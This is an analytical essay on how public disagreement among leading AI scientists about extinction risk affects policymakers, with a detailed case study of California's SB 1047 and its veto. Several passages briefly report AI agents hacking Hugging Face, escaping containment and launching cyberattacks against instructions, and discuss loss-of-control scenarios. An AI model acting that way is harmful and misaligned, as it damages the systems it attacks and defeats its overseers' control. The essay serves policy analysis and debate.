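# Public disagreement among eminent AI scientists and its effect on policymakers

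## Who disagrees, and three ways a government can read it

Leading AI scientists disagree in public about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Some of the most honoured people in the field tell governments that the danger is real and close, while others of similar standing tell them it belongs in science fiction. This split became prominent in 2023 and much more so in 2026. It is a problem for legislators and ministers because most of them cannot judge the technical arguments and would ordinarily rely on the scientists to do it.

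Existential risk, in this dispute, means the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for the chance of very large harm from AI, such as mass casualties or disabled critical infrastructure. People often confuse the two, but someone can find talk of extinction absurd and still want rules against a model that helps terrorists make a weapon. Both worries are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are usually also among the most expensive to train. The route to extinction that the scientists argue about most is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue something their operators did not want and nobody manages to stop them.

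### The scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, roughly the Nobel Prize of computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Journalists call them the "godfathers of AI". Forlini (2026) points out in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three without deep worries about the technology's risks.

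Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who left Google in 2023 and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. In September 2026 he told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the odds of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at 10% (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The same month he briefed US senators in private and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

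Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has CAN$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the dangers are "real and imminent" and named loss of control as one of three global threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power. He also granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated" in the address, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*.

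LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said there that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, so he isn't claiming that AI needs no safety work.

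Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-teaching company Coursera, said in September 2026 that extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that Ng had already told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century was about one in 10 million. The 10% that Hinton found "not unreasonable" is a million times higher, or about ten million times higher if one spreads Ng's figure evenly over the century and compares decade with decade. The comparison is rough because Hinton was declining to reject a number, which is weaker than proposing one.

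Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, sides with Hinton and Bengio. In August 2024 the three of them and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in a letter, which TIME published, that the risks from the next generation of AI are "probable and significant enough to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary".

Fei-Fei Li, best known for the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures that helped set off the deep-learning boom, is harder to place. She became executive vice president and chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD in November 2026, when AMD completed its $8.2 billion purchase of her company World Labs (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026). Newspapers tend to group her with LeCun because both opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety testing for the most expensive models. But her recent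 remarks concern the public's reaction to AI rather than the odds of extinction. In August 2026 she warned that a backlash against AI threatens technological progress (PYMNTS, *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*, 2026). She also thought Silicon Valley should examine its own part in the public's fear (小小, *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, 2026).

### The statements that made the split visible

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell but not LeCun or Ng, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes both texts. The statement called for "mitigating the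 risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, date or remedy, which is probably why people who agreed on little else could all sign it.

The next large statement, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed in October 2025, was more specific. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The prohibition would therefore stay as long as scientists of LeCun's and Hinton's standing disagree about safety, which makes their disagreement a reason for restraint. An official who thinks that scientists must agree before the state may restrict anything draws the opposite conclusion. By March 2026 the campaign had also spread well beyond scientists. *The Pro-Human AI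 Declaration* (2026) lists trade-union bodies, religious groups and parents' organisations among its endorsers.

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that senior researchers backed him, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Ng called the whole wave of warnings a publicity effort by the industry to shape regulation.

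More statements followed within weeks:

- On 28 September Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, covered a paper in which Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors.
- On 8 October Bengio (2026), in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, addressed the researchers he had trained. He admitted that for years he had minimised colleagues' arguments about the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.
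- In mid-October Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in a letter asking for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public, the subject of Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Hinton was meanwhile answering an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, described.
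- In November Hinton and Christiano repeated their warnings at a lecture series in Toronto, which Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, attended to at length, and on 20 November Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, published a further interview with Hinton.

The signed documents in this sequence come from the worried side, while LeCun and Ng answered mostly in interviews. Signature counts therefore reflect who organised and are a poor guide to how the field as a whole divides. New events haven't narrowed the gap. LeCun blamed the summer's incidents on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and said the agents did what people had asked of them. Bengio told the Security Council that agents escaping containment and launching cyberattacks were acting "against instructions".

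### Why experts were supposed to agree

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas, introducing a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described what he called epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. He argued that officials facing a technical problem often don't know which policy would serve their own interests, so they turn to people who can tell them what causes what. If those people agree, they get to define the problem and narrow the options, and some of them move into the agencies that carry out the policy. Haas's own case in that issue was the protection of the ozone layer, where atmospheric scientists and their allies in government helped bring about controls on the chemicals responsible. Agreement matters in this account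 because it stops officials from choosing whichever expert suits them. An official who dislikes Hinton's advice can get the opposite advice from LeCun, who holds the same prize for the same body of work. By Haas's criteria the six scientists above are not one epistemic community, since they disagree about cause and effect on the point at issue. On his account, each should have less influence than a member of a united group, but this doesn't explain what a government does when its experts disagree.

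### The three readings

A government can read the split as uncertainty, and investigate further before it decides. It can read the split as licence to do nothing, citing the disagreement as justification. Or it can read the split as a reason to hedge, and adopt limited measures that are worth having whichever side is right. Nobody can observe a government's state of mind, but each reading should leave evidence in the public record.

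| Reading | Reason the government states | What it does next | When it looks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Scientists disagree, so we must learn more before deciding | Holds hearings, appoints a panel, pays for research; imposes no duties yet | Sets a date for the findings and names the decision that waits for them |
| Licence | Scientists disagree, so there is no case for acting | Nothing, or it blocks measures that others propose | Sets no date and no trigger |
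| Reason to hedge | The measure is worth its cost whichever side is right | Imposes limited duties, such as reporting incidents or testing models | Sets a review date, or a threshold that tightens or loosens the duties |

The last column deserves the most weight, because a government can state a reason without acting on it. A minister who says "we need more evidence" and one who says "there is no evidence" can behave identically for a decade. An inquiry with no deadline and no decision depending on it amounts to permission to carry on.

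The Brookings commentary illustrates why the trigger matters. In July 2025 it made a reasoned case for putting existential risk behind more urgent harms. It argued that policymakers would have to face the danger eventually, but that general intelligence looked remote and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. A government could have adopted that view in good faith. Fourteen months later, scientists inside two of the leading laboratories were warning that AI research could soon be automated. Those warnings would have obliged the government to reopen the question only if it had written down "look again if AI starts doing AI research" when it adopted the view.

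European law may be an example of hedging. Constantin observes that a recital of the EU's AI Act lists help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and major accidents in critical sectors, along with loss of control, including models that copy themselves. The same paragraph thus includes both the risks Ng wants governments to prioritise and the one he dismisses. Constantin concludes that Europe settled the argument in law before it broke out. That seems too strong, because the recital resembles a hedge: it lists risks to watch for without taking a position on how likely each one is.

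Where the marks are ambiguous, it helps to ask what a government would do if LeCun and Ng announced that they now agreed with Hinton. A government that read the split as uncertainty could close its inquiry and decide. One that was hedging would keep its measures and perhaps strengthen them. One that used the split as licence not to act would have to act or find another justification. If it found one easily, the split was probably never its reason for not acting.

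### Governments with other reasons

That last possibility is common enough to need a warning. On 10 September 2026 reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned about losing to China, and put the American lead at about a year. Constantin records no appeal to scientific disagreement in the exchange. His answer is therefore a poor example of licence, since he gave a different reason and might not have been moved even if Hinton and LeCun had agreed. He also didn't speak for the whole American state. Members of Congress were proposing new rules that same week, and senators heard Hinton six days later.

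A government may make a decision because of a rival power, a budget, an industry's lobbying or an approaching election, and cite the scientists' disagreement afterwards. "The experts disagree" sounds more respectable to the public than most of those reasons. The order of events is the best evidence of this. If an official held the position before mentioning any scientist, the scientists probably did not cause it. It also helps to ask whether the same government requires experts to be unanimous in other fields, such as drug approval or flood defence, before it acts. Governments that regulate can also cite scientists for a decision made on other grounds. A legislature that wants to restrain AI companies because of jobs, children's safety or dislike of the companies will find Hinton's warnings as convenient as its opponents find LeCun's reassurances.

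## The letters for and against California's SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Prominent AI scientists campaigned for and against the bill during August and September, leaving an unusually full record of what they told a government and what the government then did.

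### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further) at a cost of more than $10 million. The most advanced models in June 2024 took roughly a tenth as many operations to train, according to an analysis by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The bill was therefore aimed at the next generation of models and probably covered none then on the market.

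Developers of these models had to guard against "critical harms", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
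- other harms of comparable gravity.

The third item comes closest to loss of control, and the list doesn't include extinction, so the bill dealt with catastrophic rather than existential risk.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing how it would test for critical harms. Before release, it had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours to the state attorney general, who could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.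 Other provisions protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to verify who their customers were, and planned a public computing cluster for researchers called CalCompute.

The bill was structured as a hedge, with limited duties and a computing threshold that a state agency would have revised every year from 2027 to keep up with the technology. The committee's staff also argued for it as a hedge, conceding that the future was unclear but insisting on the need to act. They also recommended it as a way to oversee AI that might escape human control, "potentially resulting in human extinction", a phrase they took from an open letter by AI company employees. They quoted the 2023 extinction statement as well, and named Bengio and Hinton among its signatories. Less than two months later, Wiener told a critic that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation".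 Legislators thus heard two justifications for the bill, and the one about extinction tied a fairly narrow measure to the most disputed claim in the field.

### The votes

The Senate passed an early version 32–1. On 15 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3 with large amendments. Anthropic had asked for several changes, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. The final text dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic wanted, but kept the customer checks that Anthropic wanted removed. It also required developers to take "reasonable care", whereas the June draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

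The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41–9, and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives it as 49–15. The counts probably differ because Assembly members can add or change votes after the roll call.

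The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, then passed the amended version 30 to 9, even though the amendments had made it easier on companies. The campaign against the bill may have increased the opposition, but only two fewer senators voted in favor, so most of the new opponents may have been senators who hadn't voted the first time.

### What the scientists wrote

Fei-Fei Li published the first of the scientists' August interventions in *Fortune* on the 6th. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, objected that the bill would make a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it, although no developer can foresee every use. She also thought it would require a "kill switch" in every large model, which would deter people from building on open-source models. Universities depend on these models, whose parameters anyone can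 download and alter, for teaching and research. She called the $100 million threshold arbitrary, since academic models might cross it if public funding grew, and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She didn't argue that the risk of catastrophe or extinction is small. She ended by offering to work with Wiener on a better bill.

The next day, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that the bill was "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They wrote that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. They also pointed out that the bill created no licences, did not require permission to train or release a model, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not make them strictly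 liable for a catastrophe.

The professors admitted that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain", but saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years. To investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction, they replied that companies that believed this should have no trouble accepting responsibility for them. This argument for hedging depends on the bill being cheap to obey if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The professors thought it would be, because it covered only very expensive models and the large developers had already promised to do much of what it required. Li thought the costs would fall on students, small companies and open-source programmers. The two documents therefore differ mainly on what the bill would cost and who would pay, and a reader could accept everything Li wrote and still believe Hinton about the danger.

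Li was mostly wrong about the kill switch. The committee's staff had explained in June that downloaded models would not contain one, and the final text required a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control. Her objection about liability was stronger. The June draft held the original developer responsible for a model that others had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning exceeded a high limit. The staff supported the bill but doubted that any developer could manage this. They cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), whereas OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 could begin to change a model's behaviour. If so, a stranger could make a safe model unsafe with very little data. The later change to a "reasonable care" standard eased the problem, but developers still had to test for what others might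 do to their models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the AI industry's claims about its products, supported the bill, which shows that sceptics of AI's abilities don't necessarily oppose regulation. *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Fei-Fei Li, argued that developers needed to consider only a short list of severe harms and could meet the requirement with reasonable safeguards.

Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August with *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. According to a note under the article, Wiener's office facilitated it. He shared her preference for federal rules but thought Congress too gridlocked to write any. He wrote that he had supported open source all his life, but that a developer can't recall a model after release and that people were already using one open model to generate child pornography on a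 huge scale. He praised the bill for relying on companies' self-assessments but, in the next paragraph, warned against letting corporations "grade their own homework", a tension that the independent audits in the final text partly resolve.

Only one of the academic documents directly attacked the science of risk. Researchers at seven University of California campuses, along with postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a statement that called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" and criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". Both quotations come from CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill and did not report how many people signed. In the passages CalChamber quoted, the signatories also shared Li's worry about open-source releases.

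In September, opponents addressed *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024) to Newsom. A stored copy lists 228 signatories, four of whom appear twice. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, is first. LeCun is number 208 and is listed as a professor at New York University, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. By their stated titles, nine signatories were professors of some rank, one was a lecturer, and roughly a hundred were founders, chief executives, chief technology officers or investors. The rest included engineers, students, policy advocates and about two dozen researchers in companies and universities.

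The signatories' titles are a crude guide to who was a scientist and who was in business. Łukasz Kaiser, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is listed only as an OpenAI staff member, and Stoica also co-founded a software company. Still, the letter came mainly from the technology business, with a few distinguished scientists among the signatories, so it would have been a serious mistake for a governor to read it as 228 experts against four.

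The signatories objected in the letter that the bill would stifle open-source development, investment and small companies, and that it wasn't "grounded in evidence". They made no claim there about extinction. Three of the nine professors left comments for the governor. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford defended open source, and William Wang of Santa Barbara feared for university budgets. Other signatories did cite the split among scientists. John Bradley, an associate at Presidio Technology Partners, wrote that there was "enough disagreement" about AI to justify pausing the regulatory effort, which is close to reading the split as licence. Zachary Kallenborn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wanted the risks better characterised first, which is reading it as uncertainty. Neither gave a date or described the finding that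 would settle the matter.

In a letter that Mozilla (2024) published in August, some open-source organisations told Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development but wanted the bill's text improved.

### The House Democrats and Wiener's reply

Some of the most consequential opposition came from Newsom's own party in Washington. Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that standard tests for critical harms didn't exist yet (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She found little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She urged the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration", but didn't suggest how long the study should take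 or what it should find out.

Wiener (2024) answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He listed nine other bills from the same session on matters such as deepfakes and discrimination, since California normally handles such problems one bill at a time. He relied on press accounts of expert testing and on developers' warnings about their own models as evidence of the danger of weapons. One of his witnesses, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, expected AI to be able to create new pathogens soon. That is a forecast, so it doesn't refute Lofgren's point that such harm had not been shown. Wiener's better answer was that anyone who insists on waiting until standards are completely clear will never legislate.

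On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare intervention in state politics. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill and cited Li.

Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly, and this time they cited disagreement among researchers. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said that the technical tools for carrying out the bill were underdeveloped and that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field of scope, taxonomies, and definitions". They concluded that there was not enough "evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

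Lofgren and Eshoo's conclusion doesn't follow, because people can disagree about which problems count as "AI safety", and how to sort them, while agreeing that a model might help someone attack a power grid. To support their conclusion, they needed evidence either that people disagreed about whether advanced models could cause critical harms, or that the models couldn't.

One footnote in Lofgren and Eshoo's letter cites a 2020 workshop paper that revisits a well-known list of safety problems. Another cites *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argues that sudden jumps in models' abilities are often a product of how researchers score the tests. Lofgren and Eshoo took this as debunking claims about "sparks of artificial general intelligence". But a model whose abilities grow smoothly can still become dangerous, and smooth growth should make safety testing easier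 because the danger would be easier to foresee. A third footnote, to the linguist Emily Bender's testimony at a 2023 hearing, is more relevant, since Lofgren and Eshoo present her as contradicting the bill's assumptions. The letter doesn't mention Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

The same passage contains a better argument. If researchers haven't agreed on definitions and tests, neither a company nor an auditor can tell whether the company has complied. That would be a reason to write the duties differently or to phase them in. Lofgren and Eshoo cited the lack of evidence in opposing the bill as a whole, but they welcomed several parts of it, including whistleblower protection and the public reporting requirements, which they thought would help reveal the "true risks" of frontier models.

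### The veto message

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons in a three-page message to the state Senate. Different sentences in it fit different readings of the split.

| What Newsom wrote | Reading it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California is home to "32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies" | None | It concerns the economy and would hold whatever scientists thought |
| Smaller models may prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered | Reason to hedge | It is a case for covering more models |
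| "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" | Reason to hedge | It accepts action before proof of harm |
| "To those who say there's no problem here to solve", he disagrees | Rejects licence | He denies that inaction is justified |
| The public need not settle for a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI | Uncertainty | Knowledge has to come before duties |
| He will work with legislators, experts and others on "the appropriate path forward" | Uncertainty, weakly | He names no deadline and no finding that would trigger action |

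Newsom's most important demand was for an "empirical trajectory analysis," which he didn't define. He presumably meant a study of how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities and where that leads. He also didn't say how much danger the study would have to show before he would sign a bill. The bill's test records, incident reports and audits would have provided some of the data for such a study, but only after the bill became law.

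The governor's other objections were that the bill was too narrow, because it ignored small models, and too broad, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large ones. These objections are in tension, but someone who wants rules to depend on how people use a model could hold both. That approach doesn't fit the harms in the bill well, though, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone deploys it in a hospital or a bank.

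Newsom also never mentioned a disagreement among scientists in his veto message. The "global discussion" he referred to was about whether to regulate models by their size or by their actual risks. If LeCun and Li had announced that September that they now agreed with Hinton, Newsom's objections about small models and about how people use large ones would still have applied, though his demand for evidence might have weakened.

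On the day of the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom also set up a group of experts, with Fei-Fei Li among its leaders, to advise on future rules. Senator Scott Wiener's office later quoted the group's mandate, which asked for a "science-based trajectory analysis" in nearly the same words as the veto. This is some evidence that Newsom vetoed the bill because he was uncertain about the danger, since he didn't need to commission a study if he only wanted an excuse. But the immediate effect on frontier developers was the same as if he had dismissed the danger, because the state imposed none of the bill's duties on them.

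### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's veto message gives only the reasons he chose to publish, and he faced several pressures to veto the bill. Fortune (2024) described an effort by the technology industry to defeat it. Lobbying can't fully explain the veto, because Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, and Wiener had told Lofgren that many of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the session's other AI bills. But the companies may have fought hardest against SB 1047, which targeted their most expensive products.

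Newsom mentions the state's economy in the third paragraph of his veto message, before he raises any objection to the bill. Opponents had pressed this point for weeks, and one founder who signed the open letter told Newsom that his company had begun moving its offices out of California. Wiener replied to Lofgren that companies had also threatened to leave over the state's privacy law, and that California had stayed the centre of the industry. He added that leaving wouldn't exempt them, since the bill covered anyone doing business in the state.

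Newsom's veto message shares some wording with a letter that Lofgren, a House Democrat, sent Wiener in August. She wrote that she supported governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the identical phrase when praising federal work on AI guidance. He also called AI "a technology still in its infancy", which is close to how she had described safety science. On the day of the veto, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) quoted her asking for a framework based on "empirical data". The shared wording suggests that someone in the governor's office had read her letter, or that both drew on the same briefing. It doesn't establish that the letter changed his mind, and he rejected one of her main arguments. Lofgren wanted Congress to handle the issue, as did OpenAI,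 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

The scientists' own influence is harder to trace. Li and Newsom both disliked the threshold, but she feared it would catch universities, while he feared it would miss dangerous small models. He did not raise her main complaints, about kill switches and academic research, in his veto message. Ganguli's advice to "regulate use cases" is closer to what Newsom wrote, but many business signatories gave the same advice.

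These pressures were connected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna when it asked for a veto, and the R Street Institute's coalition letter of 27 August, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, cited academics from leading universities. Scientists' objections could therefore reach the governor through lobbyists or members of Congress, and nobody outside his office can tell how much they influenced him. Public opinion probably didn't drive the veto. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that 82% of California voters supported the bill's core provisions, though the center was an ally of the sponsors and had reason to publicise a favourable poll.

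The veto does not show that Newsom believed LeCun over Hinton, or that he would have signed the bill if the scientists had agreed. The closest comparison is the legislature, whose members could read the same letters in the same month. Open disagreement among famous scientists did not stop legislators from passing the bill by three to one in the Assembly and by more than that in the Senate. But they didn't have to answer for the whole state's economy as a governor does, and many may have followed their party or expected a veto.

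## The case for holding back while leading scientists disagree

Newsom wanted evidence to come before duties, but he didn't explain why it should. Some researchers who doubt the extinction warnings have tried to explain this. LeCun argues that today's AI lacks an ability it would need to escape human control. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who was then his doctoral student, argue that nobody can estimate the danger well enough to justify restrictions. Someone can accept their argument without accepting LeCun's. Others point out that early rules do harm of their own.

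### LeCun's technical case

LeCun most recently set out his position in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, capture the knowledge in text, images and video but don't reliably understand cause and effect in the physical world. He thinks they need a "world model", which predicts how a system's actions would change the world. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he explained that these predictions allow a system to plan. A takeover would take many steps against people trying to stop it, so a machine that can't foresee the results of its actions would probably fail early.

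He gave two more reasons in Seoul, as 박 reported. Outside mathematics and software, he said, current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He also expects AI to advance gradually in many fields, so he thinks no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule humanity.

LeCun's point about the physical world has held up best. He noted that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training, and *World Models* (2026), a June research survey, describes language-only systems as fragile on tasks that need physical understanding. His claim that language models can't plan looks weaker, because the same survey describes a fairly small language model that, paired with a planning algorithm, produced better plans than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step.

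*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that LeCun confuses what a language model outputs with what it represents internally. One of its examples is OthelloGPT, which outputs only moves in the board game Othello, but researchers can read the state of the board from its internal activity. A board game is much simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen, but the example shows that a system trained to predict the next item in a sequence can form a world model of some kind.

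The claim that has held up worst is an older one of LeCun's, reported in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, that language models spend the same amount of computation on every response and can't think at length about hard problems. Newer models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

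Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work for months. He concludes that the proof doesn't amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. That seems right, but it does little to ease concerns about misuse, because a skilled person would be guiding the system in that case too.

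LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics and software in October, so the proof doesn't contradict his latest position. But the exception is large, because the scientists who fear loss of control worry mostly about software, such as agents that break into networks or AI that does AI research, and neither requires a robot that can do physical chores.

LeCun told MIT Technology Review that human-level AI will come, though not from language models and not within two years. Digital Watch reports that he thought it achievable in five to ten years. His company AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build systems that can plan. According to a summary quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, V-JEPA 2, a model built on his approach, learned from less than 62 hours of robot video to make robot arms pick up and place objects in two laboratories it had no data from. If LeCun succeeds, AI will have the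 ability it now lacks, and his reassurance will depend entirely on safety engineering.

LeCun is confident that engineers can make AI safe. He told an audience in 2023 that worrying about this now is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (reported in Fortune, 2023). He expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. But jet aircraft became safe partly because regulators imposed standards and investigators learned from crashes, so the comparison supports safety rules, as LeCun seems to accept. It does not apply to an accident that no one survives to investigate.

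LeCun also told Forlini that this summer's incidents with AI agents were "totally preventable", and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same criticism that week and gave it as a main reason why AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun seems more confident than the researcher that companies will fix the problem.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

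Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to convince a sceptic of a forecast, and think all three fail for forecasts of human extinction.

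A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers do this when they set a driver's premium using the accident records of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

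When there are no past cases, a forecaster can sometimes use a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate the computing power that AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but this rests on shaky assumptions and has no bearing on loss of control.

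That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

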